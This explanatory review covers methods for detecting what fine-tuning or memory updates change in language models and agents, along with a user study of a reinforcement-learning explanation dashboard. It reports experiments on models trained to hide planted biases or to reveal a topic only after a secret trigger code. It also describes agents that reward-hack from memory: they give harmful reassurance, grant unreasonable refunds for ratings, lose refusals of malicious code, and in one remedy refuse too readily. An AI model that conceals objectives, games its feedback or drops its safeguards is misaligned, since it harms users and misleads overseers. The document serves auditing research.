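Kassem and colleagues also chose text that would make the change easier to see. They collected answers to 200,000 general prompts, half from each version of the model, and ran both versions on all the answers. Answers written by the fine-tuned model are more likely to contain signs of what it learned.

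They tested ten planted changes of the same four kinds, in models with up to 9 billion weights. A method succeeded if it found a feature that responded most strongly to relevant text and, when steered, changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier crosscoder that also set aside shared features succeeded on six, and two simpler versions succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of them). These rates can't be compared with the 91% above, which measured whether an auditor could name the change.

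The features also revealed side effects. In the models trained on bad advice, one feature controlled harmful answers and another refusals. Strengthening the refusal feature made the model refuse harmless requests, and weakening it made the model comply with harmful ones. A developer who knew only that the training data contained bad financial advice might not think to check refusals.

The result for the cat model was weaker. Steering had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts but worked better when the researchers asked about favourite animals.

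To compare their method with activation differences, Kassem and colleagues gave a language model the most relevant texts and two steered answers for each change, without telling it what the training was about. It received grades similar to those for activation differences on false facts and bad advice, equal on the guessing game, and lower on the cat model. The comparison is only approximate because the graders were different and the auditor using activation differences could question the model it was auditing. By default, the dictionary's training text also included the fine-tuning data, although Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it.

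A method for finding differences might also find some that aren't there. Kassem and colleagues ran theirs on two identical copies of a model, and every feature's share stayed within 0.01 of 0.5. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical copies have identical activations. Comparing two versions that differed only through harmless training would be a harder test.

According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), differences found with a crosscoder can arise partly from how the dictionary was trained. In a toy model with known features, one apparent gap between shared and exclusive features was present with 1,024 dictionary entries for 700 true factors but disappeared with 4,096 entries for 450. Kassem and colleagues tried a dictionary more than six times larger and found similar performance, which partly addresses this concern for their ten models.

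Features can also help identify which training data caused a change. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Minegishi and colleagues on a model trained on a mixture of secure and insecure examples. When they removed the half of the data closest to features for toxic content, the number of misaligned outputs fell from 87 to 57. Removing the same number of examples at random helped less. This links a type of training data to an unwanted change, but doesn't measure how much each example contributed.

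### Higher scores for words the model never writes

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two versions without looking at their activations. They use logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For token $v$ after text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

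where $\ell$ is the logit. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score of "cake" by 3 in the middle of an article about football. If nothing else changes, a small probability becomes about 20 times larger, since $e^3 \approx 20$. One chance in ten million becomes one in 500,000, and a person reading the model's output would almost certainly never notice.

The method counts such shifts. It typically compares the two versions of the model at each of the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts, or 30,000 positions in all. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. Both versions must divide text into the same tokens.

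When training has taught a model several things, a single ranking mixes them together, so Kocher and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens whose scores rise in the same places. In a model taught false facts about cakes and code comments, the method separated baking words from programming words fairly well. It also produced a group of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the invented documents. An auditor who didn't know about those headings might waste time looking for a behaviour that explained the fragments.

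Diff Mining seems to work better than activation differences when ordinary data dilute the planted documents. Kocher and colleagues tested mixtures ranging from no ordinary data to twice as much ordinary as planted data. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and an auditor given its tokens earned higher grades. This helps answer the objection about narrow training, but the evidence is limited to one false-fact topic in one model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights. The comparison also used the logit lens to read the activation differences, although Minder and colleagues had found Patchscope more effective.

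A more realistic test used a model that had been given 52 biases and then trained to hide them. The planted biases were false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. The original version of this model comes from an auditing game in which teams had to discover its hidden objective. *AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

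On an open copy with 70 billion weights, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "Chocolate" was among the most strongly raised tokens at 12.5% of the places, and "Kotlin", a programming language with its own planted bias, was among them at 14.9%. But someone who sees "chocolate" among the tokens can't tell whether the model recommends it, avoids it or just mentions it more often. Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of biases they already had, whereas an auditor would have to work out the biases from the tokens.

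The results also depend on which text the auditor uses. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matched a bias about how to write probabilities. An auditor could therefore miss a change that matters only in rare situations, unless the chosen text happens to resemble those situations.

### Asking the model what changed

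The easiest explanation to read would be a sentence in which the model itself describes how training changed it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train models to write such sentences with a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first make thousands of fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a planted change they can describe. They then train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that each version correctly answers a question about its own change when the adapter is added.

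If $M_i$ is a fine-tuned version, $q_i$ the question and $y_i$ the right answer, the adapter $A$ minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i \oplus A}(y_i \mid q_i)$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the adapter to the model and $n$ is the number of versions. The formula penalises the adapter whenever the combined model gives the right answer a low probability. The real test is whether the adapter also works on changes that weren't in its training.

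In the first experiment, each version had a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret code. One version brought up American basketball whenever a message opened with a code starting with 432, and otherwise behaved normally. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 such versions, trained the adapter on 4,660 and tested it on the remaining 100. In the second, each version had read 100 invented news stories about one event and had to produce the headline. There were 8,860 of these, again with 100 for testing. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the truth, with these results for Qwen3 with 4 billion weights:

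| Adapter | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None, same question asked directly | 1.21 | 1.00 |

The model's description of its own training was almost useless without an adapter, but with the right one it was about as good as the guess of an auditor who knew the secret code and could ask 20 questions. The topic adapter also worked when the researchers replaced the code with an invisible character, a kind of trigger new to the adapter.

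However, an adapter trained on one kind of change was nearly useless on the other. Every training example also contained a change to report, so an adapter's confident answer isn't evidence that anything changed. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to name the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters failed all 100 tests on each of five models. A user might therefore learn that a model has a hidden interest in basketball but not when it appears, and would struggle to confirm the claim by testing the model.

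Later work covers a wider range of changes. *AuditBench* contains 56 models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours and trained not to disclose it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that its adapter named the planted behaviour at least some of the time in 50 of them, and did better than every other method tested on that set. This is much stronger evidence that the method generalises than Goel and colleagues' results, because the adapter wasn't trained on models like these. But naming the behaviour at least some of the time is a weak standard for an explanation that a user might see only once.

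Another weakness is that the labels can be incomplete. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the fine-tuned weights as $\theta_i = \theta_0 + \tau_i$, where $\theta_0$ is the original weights and $\tau_i$ the change, and defines the goal as a faithful description of the behavioural change that $\tau_i$ encodes. To train with labels, someone has to write that description. If training on bad medical advice also makes a model reckless about money, an adapter trained on a label that mentions only medicine learns to leave out the side effect.

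For now, a model's description of how it has changed is a lead to investigate. It deserves some trust if the adapter has passed tests on new examples of the same kind of change, and very little otherwise.

### Who could use each method

The methods differ in the access they need and in how much interpretation they leave to the reader.

| Method | What it needs | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
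| Activation differences | Activations of both versions | Tokens and samples of steered text |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations of both versions and a newly trained dictionary | A few features, with example texts and steered answers |
| Diff Mining | Next-token scores of both versions | A ranked list of tokens |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Weights of the changed version and an adapter trained on thousands of labelled changes | A phrase or sentence |

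Of these, an ordinary user could read only the sentence from Diff Interpretation Tuning without help, but would have no way to tell whether it was correct. A developer could use the list from Diff Mining to decide what to test next. Interpreting activation differences and crosscoder features requires an expert, or an automated auditor, who can recognise an artefact and design a test of what a feature does.

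These judgements are based on the form of the output. All four teams used language models as graders, and two also used them as auditors, so the scores don't show how well people would understand the results.

### Changes that nobody planted

Researchers studying real training have no known correct answer to compare their explanation with, but they can check it in other ways. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the difference between original models and versions trained to reason step by step. For each pair of models, they identified between 5 and 15 types of reasoning step, such as checking a result, and found a steering direction for each type in the original model. They then built a hybrid in which the original model generated the text, and the reasoning model determined when to steer it and towards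 which type of step.

The score is the share of the improvement that the hybrid recovers. If the original model solves 40% of problems, the reasoning model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid recovers 30 of the 40 percentage points, or 75%. The average score was about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for four models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly taught the models when to use abilities they already had, while imitation gave them new ones.

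That fits the results, although part of the hybrid's success comes from the continuous help it gets from the finished reasoning model. The low score also shows that the explanation left out most of what those models had learned. A list of tokens doesn't show how much it leaves out. When Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a model that had imitated another's reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which seems right, but much else may have changed too.

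Changes are harder to find in a system that learns in use. It may receive a long series of small updates from many users on many subjects, which is closer to the diluted training, where activation differences failed to reveal the change, than to training on 40,000 documents about cakes. Its designers also don't know what to look for. OpenAI's tests, for example, missed that a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

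Some work has studied successive checkpoints, but without planted changes. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compared 30 of the 267 checkpoints that the Allen Institute for AI published from the training of one open model. It found a general trend, but the model's representations were inconsistent from one checkpoint to another. A difference between two neighbouring checkpoints may therefore be a fluctuation rather than a lasting change.

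*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes stage-wise diffing, a method for following individual features over time. It retrains a feature dictionary on each checkpoint and keeps the numbering the same, so feature 12 should represent the same idea throughout. The angle between a feature's old and new directions shows how far it has moved. Every checkpoint must have the same architecture and vocabulary, which would often be true of a series of updates to one product. However, the paper used the method to track one large step, from a language model to a version that also handles images.

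The choice of reference copy affects which changes a comparison can detect. Suppose each update shifts a feature by 0.02 in the same direction and the developer ignores shifts below 0.1 as noise. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one would never flag the change, but comparing it with the version from ten updates earlier would show a shift of 0.2. A result from Minder and colleagues suggests that an older reference can work. When they compared ten fine-tuned chat models with the raw models from before chat training, the auditor's grades were about as good as when the reference was the chat models before fine-tuning. However, the planted training in that test was narrow and came last. A gradual change spread over many mixed updates may not stand out from the other changes made since the reference copy.

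## Experiments with agents that store what they learn as text

If a system wrote down what it learned, nobody would have to decode the change from activations or token scores. Many agents built on language models do roughly this. They keep notes from finished tasks and consult them before starting a new one, while the model's weights stay fixed.

Suppose the shop's owner also runs an agent that answers customers. A customer complains about a late parcel, the agent offers a refund, and the customer gives it five stars. The agent then goes over the record of the conversation and writes a lesson: "Offer a refund when a parcel is late." When another complaint arrives, a search program picks out the stored entries closest to it in meaning and adds them to the model's prompt. If the lesson works badly, the agent can revise it. In symbols, a model $\pi_\theta$ with fixed weights $\theta$ receives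 a task $x$ and the entries $M(x)$ retrieved for it, and its response is

$$y = \pi_\theta([x; M(x)])$$

An update is now a change to the memory $M$, which is much easier to inspect than a change to the weights. The owner can read an entry, correct its wording, or delete it without changing the others. If the system also stores a date and a link to the source conversation, she knows when and from what the agent learned the lesson. She still doesn't know how the agent's behaviour will change, because the agent may not act on its notes.

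### Adding entries instead of rewriting the file

The simplest way to revise notes is to have the model rewrite the whole file after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can fail. An earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had built up 18,282 tokens of notes on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving simulated apps such as email. At the next step, the model rewrote them in 122 tokens. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no notes. An auditor comparing the two files could have learned only that almost all the notes had been removed.

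ACE, the paper's own system, keeps a list of separate entries. The model attempts a task and marks which entries helped or misled it. It then writes lessons from the attempt as new entries or small corrections, and an ordinary program merges them into the list. Each entry has an identifier and a count of how often the model marked it helpful or harmful, so a person could follow the list's history as a series of small edits.

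On AppWorld, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.5% after practising on training tasks, without access to correct answers. Without that practice, it reached 56.1%. Dynamic Cheatsheet reached 51.9%. The agent could see whether its code ran, which gave it reliable feedback. Labelling items in financial filings provided no such feedback. On that task, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% when it had to judge its own answers, but raised it to 76.7% when it received the correct ones.

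A lesson can therefore be readable but wrong. The counts of helpful and harmful uses offer limited protection against this, because the same language model did all the jobs in these experiments. A misconception could lead the model to write a false lesson and then mark that lesson as helpful.

Long files are also hard to check. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a later system that also revises its own method of writing notes. It reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs, and its notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task. At the usual three-quarters of a word per token, the longest file would be about 65,000 words, the length of a novel, so an owner could read any entry but would probably not read them all.

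### Training written lessons into the weights

Notes take up space in the prompt, and a model can use only so many. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit by having the model write lessons and then training it to behave as if it had read them.

The agents played two small text games without being told the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid without falling into either of two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target in a six-by-six grid. After every move the game returned a description of what had happened and an updated map, but no numerical reward.

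In the first stage, the model reads the record of a game, usually along with the lessons it has listed so far, and adds new lessons to the list. It does this for 15 to 50 games. Dong and colleagues ran the whole process ten times with different random seeds, producing ten collections of lessons.

The second stage uses two copies of the model. The teacher stays fixed and has one of the collections in its prompt. The student sees only the game. The student writes a response, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's by minimising

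$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\Vert\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the game so far, $e$ the collection of lessons, $y$ the student's response and $y_{<t}$ the part of it before token $t$. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they match.

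Suppose there is a hole on the left. The student gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher, with a lesson about holes in its prompt, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51$. If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04. The student now mostly avoids the hole, even without the lesson in its prompt. The trained model then plays new games, and the cycle repeats.

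The table shows the percentage of games won on 128 new maps, averaged over ten runs.

| Game and model | Source of lessons | No lessons | Lessons in the prompt | Lessons trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 4 billion weights | Own games | 7.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion weights | Own games | 7.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion weights | A larger model | 7.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 |

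The gains are large, but the models still lost most of their games, and the game worlds are tiny compared with anything a deployed agent would meet. The weights also stayed fixed during play, so the models were retrained frequently rather than updated continuously.

After the second stage, a reader can no longer match a change in the weights to a particular lesson, because each training example uses one of the ten collections at random. The developer can keep the text as a record, but deleting an entry no longer affects the model. The record also doesn't fully describe what the model learned, since the trained models did better than the same models with the lessons in their prompts. To find out what the model learned, the developer would have to go back to comparing checkpoints. Dong and colleagues describe a variant that pairs each game's lessons only with situations from that game. This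 would preserve some of the link between experience and training, but they did not use it in their experiments.

The lessons they print for Sokoban show why this matters. On the map, X is the box and O is its target, but the model's lessons describe X as an obstacle and O as the place the player should walk to. Anyone who knows the game would notice the mistake at once. It may come from the researchers' prompt, which replaced the rules with an instruction to "reach the goal". The success rate still rose, perhaps because the lessons also included sound advice, such as checking the current map for walls before each move.

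A person can delete a false lesson in seconds while it is still text, but not after training, when it no longer exists as a separate sentence. Dong and colleagues trained on the lessons without human review, but a review would fit naturally just before training.

### When experience makes an agent less careful

The Sokoban lesson was false, but an agent can also learn something accurate that its designers would not want it to act on. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of rated actions in which a shortcut had scored well, then a new request where the same shortcut would do harm. In one case, an agent whose reassuring answers had earned good ratings told a person with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths.

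Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases when the prompt included these histories. None of the models tested took it without a history. Shao and colleagues call this behavior reward hacking during deployment. Because they wrote the histories by hand, the experiment shows how agents respond to a misleading memory but not how often agents create one.

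A simulation of 100 rounds of customer service comes closer to answering that second question. The agent wrote its own memory, and every ten rounds the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues conclude that the agent learned from this incident to connect refunds with ratings. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the timing. They could have checked it directly by deleting the memory entry about that refund and repeating the test.

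*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the underlying mechanism, in which agents store the interactions that received good feedback and later retrieve them for similar tasks. If the feedback measures the intended goal poorly, the memory fills with examples of how to exploit the feedback. Readable memory helps here, because an owner who finds a run of refunds that earned five-star ratings can see the problem before it costs her much.

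Other harmful changes aren't visible in any single entry. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent learn strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, then asked it to write malicious programs. The share of requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same tendency in seven models that had gathered experience only from harmless web and household tasks. On a test of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o complied with 37% before it had any experience and 51% afterwards. To check whether the longer prompt alone could have caused the rise, they replaced the lessons with system instructions of the same length, and the rate was 38%. Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agent less safe, and gathering more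 experience did not restore the agents' original caution.

Zhao and colleagues examined cases that had changed from safe to unsafe and found that most involved ordinary instructions for completing tasks, such as opening a container and placing an object in it. In the household tests, however, 18% to 39% of the changes, depending on the model, came mainly from lessons that corrected the format of the agent's output. The agent had been safe in those cases because it was failing at the task, so the overall rise in unsafe cases somewhat overstates how much caution it lost.

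An owner reading such a file would find nothing to delete, because each lesson is harmless on its own and they cause trouble only in combination. She would have to test how the agent responds to harmful requests after each batch of updates, even if the batch looked sensible.

The remedies tried so far help only partly. Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently. For the coding agent, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. In the cases with misleading histories, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Zhao and colleagues stored examples of refusals alongside the agent's other experience. This held down the rate of unsafe behaviour, but the agent learned to refuse too readily and so completed fewer harmless tasks.

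### Testing whether an entry drives behaviour

A stored lesson is a faithful explanation only if the agent's behaviour depends on its content. The direct test is to remove or alter the entry and see whether behaviour changes as the text predicts. For an entry $e$, a behaviour $b$ and a situation $x$, the effect of removal is

$$E(e) = \Pr(b \mid x, M) - \Pr(b \mid x, M \setminus \{e\})$$

where $M \setminus \{e\}$ is the memory without that entry. If the shop's agent refunds 80% of late parcels with its refund lesson and 30% without it, the effect is 0.5. The lesson should make little difference to complaints about the wrong colour. Reversing it to "Never offer a refund when a parcel is late" should push refunds for late parcels below 30%. If refunds stay at 80% whatever the owner does to the entry, something else is producing them.

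Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest tests of this kind in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, which comes from the same research group as the safety experiments. They altered the memories of four kinds of agent, using 13 language models and nine sets of tasks. They altered raw records, which preserve the steps of earlier tasks, separately from condensed lessons. They removed the content of the records, shuffled the steps or substituted records of unrelated tasks. They removed the content of the lessons, damaged some of the words, substituted irrelevant advice or replaced everything with meaningless symbols.

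Agents depended heavily on the records and very little on the lessons. In a simulated household, a team of agents using a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights completed 78.4% of tasks. Replacing one set of records with irrelevant ones cut this to 47.8%, while replacing the lessons with symbols cut it only to 77.6%. Larger models did better overall but did not use the lessons more faithfully.

One possible explanation is that detailed records made the lessons redundant. To check, Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, an agent that stores only lessons. Removing the lessons reduced its success on all four websites it used. But damaging them, substituting irrelevant ones or filling the space with symbols made little difference, and sometimes helped slightly. Having a block of text labelled as experience seems to improve performance, whatever the text contains. An owner who read the lessons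 to learn why the agent had improved would be misled.

Two features of the design limit this conclusion. First, the damaged lessons were still mostly readable because only some words were replaced, so an agent could still have followed them. The symbols are a better test for this reason. Second, the experiments measured how often agents succeeded, not whether they took the actions a lesson recommends. An agent might stop taking those actions when the lesson is removed and still finish the task another way.

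Zhao and colleagues also examined web tasks in which an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them, and found that agents sometimes seemed to follow lessons too closely. For the two smaller models, most of these failures came from lessons that drew the agent away from the user's request. In one task, a user asked for the refund on a cancelled order. The agent cited a lesson against opening an order's details when the total was already visible, and reported $2,126.32. Without lessons, it opened the details and gave the correct figure of $365.42. However, the two runs looked at different orders, so the lesson may not fully explain the mistake.

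These results also affect how to interpret the group's safety experiments, some of which also used ReasoningBank. The researchers concluded that the content of the lessons made agents less safe, because system instructions of the same length did not. But that comparison can't show whether the cause was the meaning of the lessons or just the presence of a section labelled as past experience. Repeating the safety tests with symbols in place of the lessons would show which it was.

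The hand-written histories from Shao and colleagues come closest to testing a prediction. The researchers knew which shortcut each history favoured. Most of the leading models' answers used that shortcut, and the behaviour disappeared when the researchers removed the history. The histories listed specific actions and ratings, much like raw records, which fits the finding that agents use records more faithfully than general advice. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents with misleading memories, also reports that unsafe behaviour dropped substantially when the experimenters removed the memory.

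Dong and colleagues' results look like an exception. In Sokoban, putting raw records in the prompt raised the success rate only to 10.9%, compared with 18.2% for lessons. The quality of the records may explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues mostly supplied records of successful attempts, whereas Dong and colleagues' model was losing more than nine games in ten when it produced its records.

### What remains after deletion

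All these experiments removed or altered whole sections of memory, but an owner who objects to one lesson will usually want to delete a single entry. The effect of deleting one entry is harder to test. If the agent has stored the refund lesson twice in different words, deleting either copy changes nothing, and the owner might wrongly conclude that the lesson has no influence. Many agents also retrieve a fixed number of entries, often three. When one is deleted, the next closest match takes its place, so the test compares two different sets of lessons. Leaving the slot blank would avoid this, but the test would then not show what the agent will do after an ordinary deletion.

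Deleting an entry also doesn't undo its past effects. The refund lesson may have led to a month of generous refunds, good ratings and further lessons, such as "Customers respond well to compensation." Those later lessons stay in the file after the original is deleted. Removing the entry today is an intervention, which shows what the entry contributes to the present memory. Showing what the agent would have learned if it had never written the entry would take a replay. To undo the later lessons, the owner would need a record of which entries were in the prompt when the agent wrote each one.

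Zhang and colleagues suggest that readable entries could allow selective unlearning, in which experts remove information that is outdated or incorrect, or that privacy law requires them to delete. They leave this for future work. Their experiments measured accuracy and cost and had no human participants, so they did not test whether a person who reads an agent's notes can predict what the agent will do next or choose the right entry to delete.

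## A study of engineers reading a dashboard of a learning system's goals

An agent's notes are readable from the start, but the shop's server program stores what it has learned as numbers. Its programmer can make those numbers more informative by writing the reward as a sum of parts, one for each goal, and having the program estimate the value of each part. Metzger and colleagues tested whether engineers can use a dashboard built on such estimates. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, and only 55 of them included a study with people.

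### A separate value for each goal

The technique is known as reward decomposition. Researchers originally proposed it to improve learning, and Juozapaitis and colleagues later used it to explain decisions. Suppose the shop's reward has one part each for customer satisfaction, revenue and cost. The program keeps a separate action value for each part and chooses the action with the highest total:

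$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q_c(s,a)$ is the value for goal $c$ of action $a$ in situation $s$. Each estimate learns from its own part of the reward, $r_c$, with nearly the same rule as an ordinary action value:

$$Q_c^{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^*) - Q_c(s,a)\,\big]$$

The estimates for every goal use the same action $a^*$, the one with the highest total in the next situation $s'$. Otherwise the cost estimate would be based on a future with few servers and the satisfaction estimate on a future with many, and their sum wouldn't describe anything the program could do.

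The numbers below are an illustration and do not come from the study.

| Action | Satisfaction | Revenue | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| Add a server, before the update | 5 | 2 | −4 | 3 |
| Add a server, after the update | 7 | 2 | −4 | 5 |

Before the update, the program does nothing, because doing nothing has a total value of 4 and adding a server has a total of 3. The update raises the satisfaction value of adding a server from 5 to 7, so its total rises to 5 and the program now adds one. If the program stored only totals, the programmer would just see the 3 become a 5. The total would change in the same way if the cost value rose from −4 to −2, but then the program would have learned that servers cost less, not that customers are happier with an extra one. Storing the two values separately shows the programmer which one changed.

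They don't show which experience was responsible, and the programmer can see the change only if she has kept the old values.

### Three signals for an engineer

A program that makes thousands of decisions produces far more split values than anyone can read. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) therefore combines reward decomposition with interestingness elements, a method by Sequeira and Gervasio that uses statistics collected during operation to pick out moments worth a person's attention. Reward decomposition can explain a decision but doesn't show which decisions need explaining. Interestingness elements do, but they don't explain the decisions they pick out. The combined tool, XRL-DINE, produces three signals.

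The "uncertain action" signal marks decisions that go against one of the goals. For each goal, the tool measures how unequal the available actions' values are. It marks the decision if this inequality passes a threshold, $\rho$, and the program did not choose the best action for that goal. After the update in the illustration, doing nothing is still 3 points better for cost. If that gap is large enough, the dashboard marks the decision in the colour of the cost goal and prints an explanation that doing nothing would be better for cost, but adding a server for satisfaction is currently more important.

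The name of this signal, "uncertainty", is misleading. Sequeira and Gervasio called an agent certain if it nearly always took the same action in a situation. That test doesn't work for a program that almost always takes its highest-valued action, so Feit and colleagues measured the actions' values instead. They renamed the signal "important interaction", since a large gap between the values means that the choice matters a lot for that goal. The later user study describes much the same calculation but calls the result uncertainty, even though it detects a conflict between goals. A program can face such a conflict even when its estimates are excellent, and may face none when it knows almost nothing about a situation.

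Another signal marks high and low points for each goal. A situation's value for a goal is the value of the best action available there. The tool marks a high point when the current situation is worth more than every situation that could come next, and a low point when it is worth less than all of them. A second threshold, $\phi$, sets how large the difference must be. To predict what could come next, XRL-DINE trains an extra neural network on stored experience, which takes a lot of data. Metzger and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because they want to explain the program after its learning has first settled. The need for data matters more for updates that follow drift. If the shop switches to slower servers, most of the stored experience comes from the old ones, so these marks may be wrong when the programmer wants to see what the program is learning.

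The last signal, dominance, is a bar for each action, divided by goal. Large values can hide small differences, so a second chart subtracts the value of the worst action for each goal. After the update in the illustration, this leaves 4 points of satisfaction for adding a server, 3 points of cost for doing nothing, and zero for everything else. The difference between the actions is still 1, but it is easier to see what the choice depends on.

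An engineer can change the thresholds while the system runs. In a trial of 62,000 steps, Feit and colleagues found that changing $\rho$ could raise the share of marked decisions from almost none to almost all. A dashboard with few marks may therefore mean that the goals rarely conflict, or only that someone has set the threshold high.

The dashboard uses one timeline to show, from top to bottom, the system's state, the rewards for each goal, the chosen actions and the marked conflicts. Selecting a step shows its bars.

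### What the dashboard showed during a rise in requests

The study used SWIM, a simulated web application that the researchers ran on records of real traffic. The program can add or remove servers and adjust a "dimmer", which sets how many pages include optional extras such as recommendations. The extras bring in revenue but take computing power. The reward gives satisfaction a weight of 4, revenue 2 and cost 1.

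The researchers chose a stretch that begins at step 22,575, when learning had first converged. As requests increase, the program cuts the number of servers from ten to eight and lowers the dimmer from 0.1 to zero. It gives up revenue for satisfaction and lower costs. Adding a server would have been better for revenue alone during most of this stretch, and the dashboard marks the conflict.

At the thirteenth step of the stretch, the program leaves everything as it is. Satisfaction contributes most to the value of that choice, but it would not have put the choice ahead of adding a server without the much smaller contribution from cost. An engineer who looked only for the tallest bar would give the wrong reason for the decision.

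At the next step, the program adds a server. An update could have caused this, but the situation has also changed, and the bars reflect both. A random trial would be easier to recognise, because the chosen action would usually not have the highest total. To isolate the effect of the update, the engineer would have to run the new situation through the previous checkpoint and compare the bars. XRL-DINE doesn't include that comparison, although the split values would make it easy to read.

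### Eight questions for 54 engineers

Metzger and colleagues ran their study as an online questionnaire in early 2023. Fifty-four people completed it, and the researchers excluded partial answers from 23 others. After an introduction to SWIM and the dashboard, participants answered eight multiple-choice questions about 21 steps of the program's operation. The questions covered why the system was in a particular state, why the program had chosen one action over another, and which goals it was pursuing. The researchers withheld the reward formulas, so participants had to answer from the dashboard.

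Participants answered 76% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 21% for random guessing. A third answered all eight correctly. Scores on individual questions ranged from 61% to 94%. The two lowest, 61% and 63%, were for questions about why the program had chosen one action over another. A programmer would probably ask that kind of question after an update changed one of the program's choices.

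Participants averaged 0.67 correct answers per minute, or about a minute and a half per correct answer. The paper mistakenly gives the time as two-thirds of a minute. A minute and a half is quick enough for debugging, but too slow for anyone to check every decision a busy system makes.

Participants' answers to the statements about usefulness were 64% positive and 15% negative. Their answers about ease of use were 53% positive and 28% negative. Nearly a third had trouble learning to operate the dashboard, and several criticised its visual design.

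### How much of the score came from the tool

This version of the study had no comparison group. Metzger and colleagues argued that people without XRL-DINE would have no realistic chance of understanding the program's decisions, so the comparison would be unfair. But they were assuming the answer to the question a comparison group would test. People who saw only ordinary charts of traffic, rewards and actions could still work out some of the answers, and anyone who knows about websites can guess that removing a server saves money, so a comparison group might do much better than 21%.

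*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends that every study include a group that gets no explanation, to check whether people's performance without help is close to random or biased. For XRL-DINE, the most informative comparison would probably be between a group that sees the complete dashboard and a group that sees the same timeline without the three signals.

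The journal version, which Metzger and colleagues published in 2024, has a control group. Some of its 73 software engineers had access to XRL-DINE and some did not. The study also measured how confident they were in their answers, which matters because an explanation could make people surer of wrong answers. The 76% comes from the earlier version, which had no control group, so it shows that people can read the dashboard but not how much the dashboard improved their understanding.

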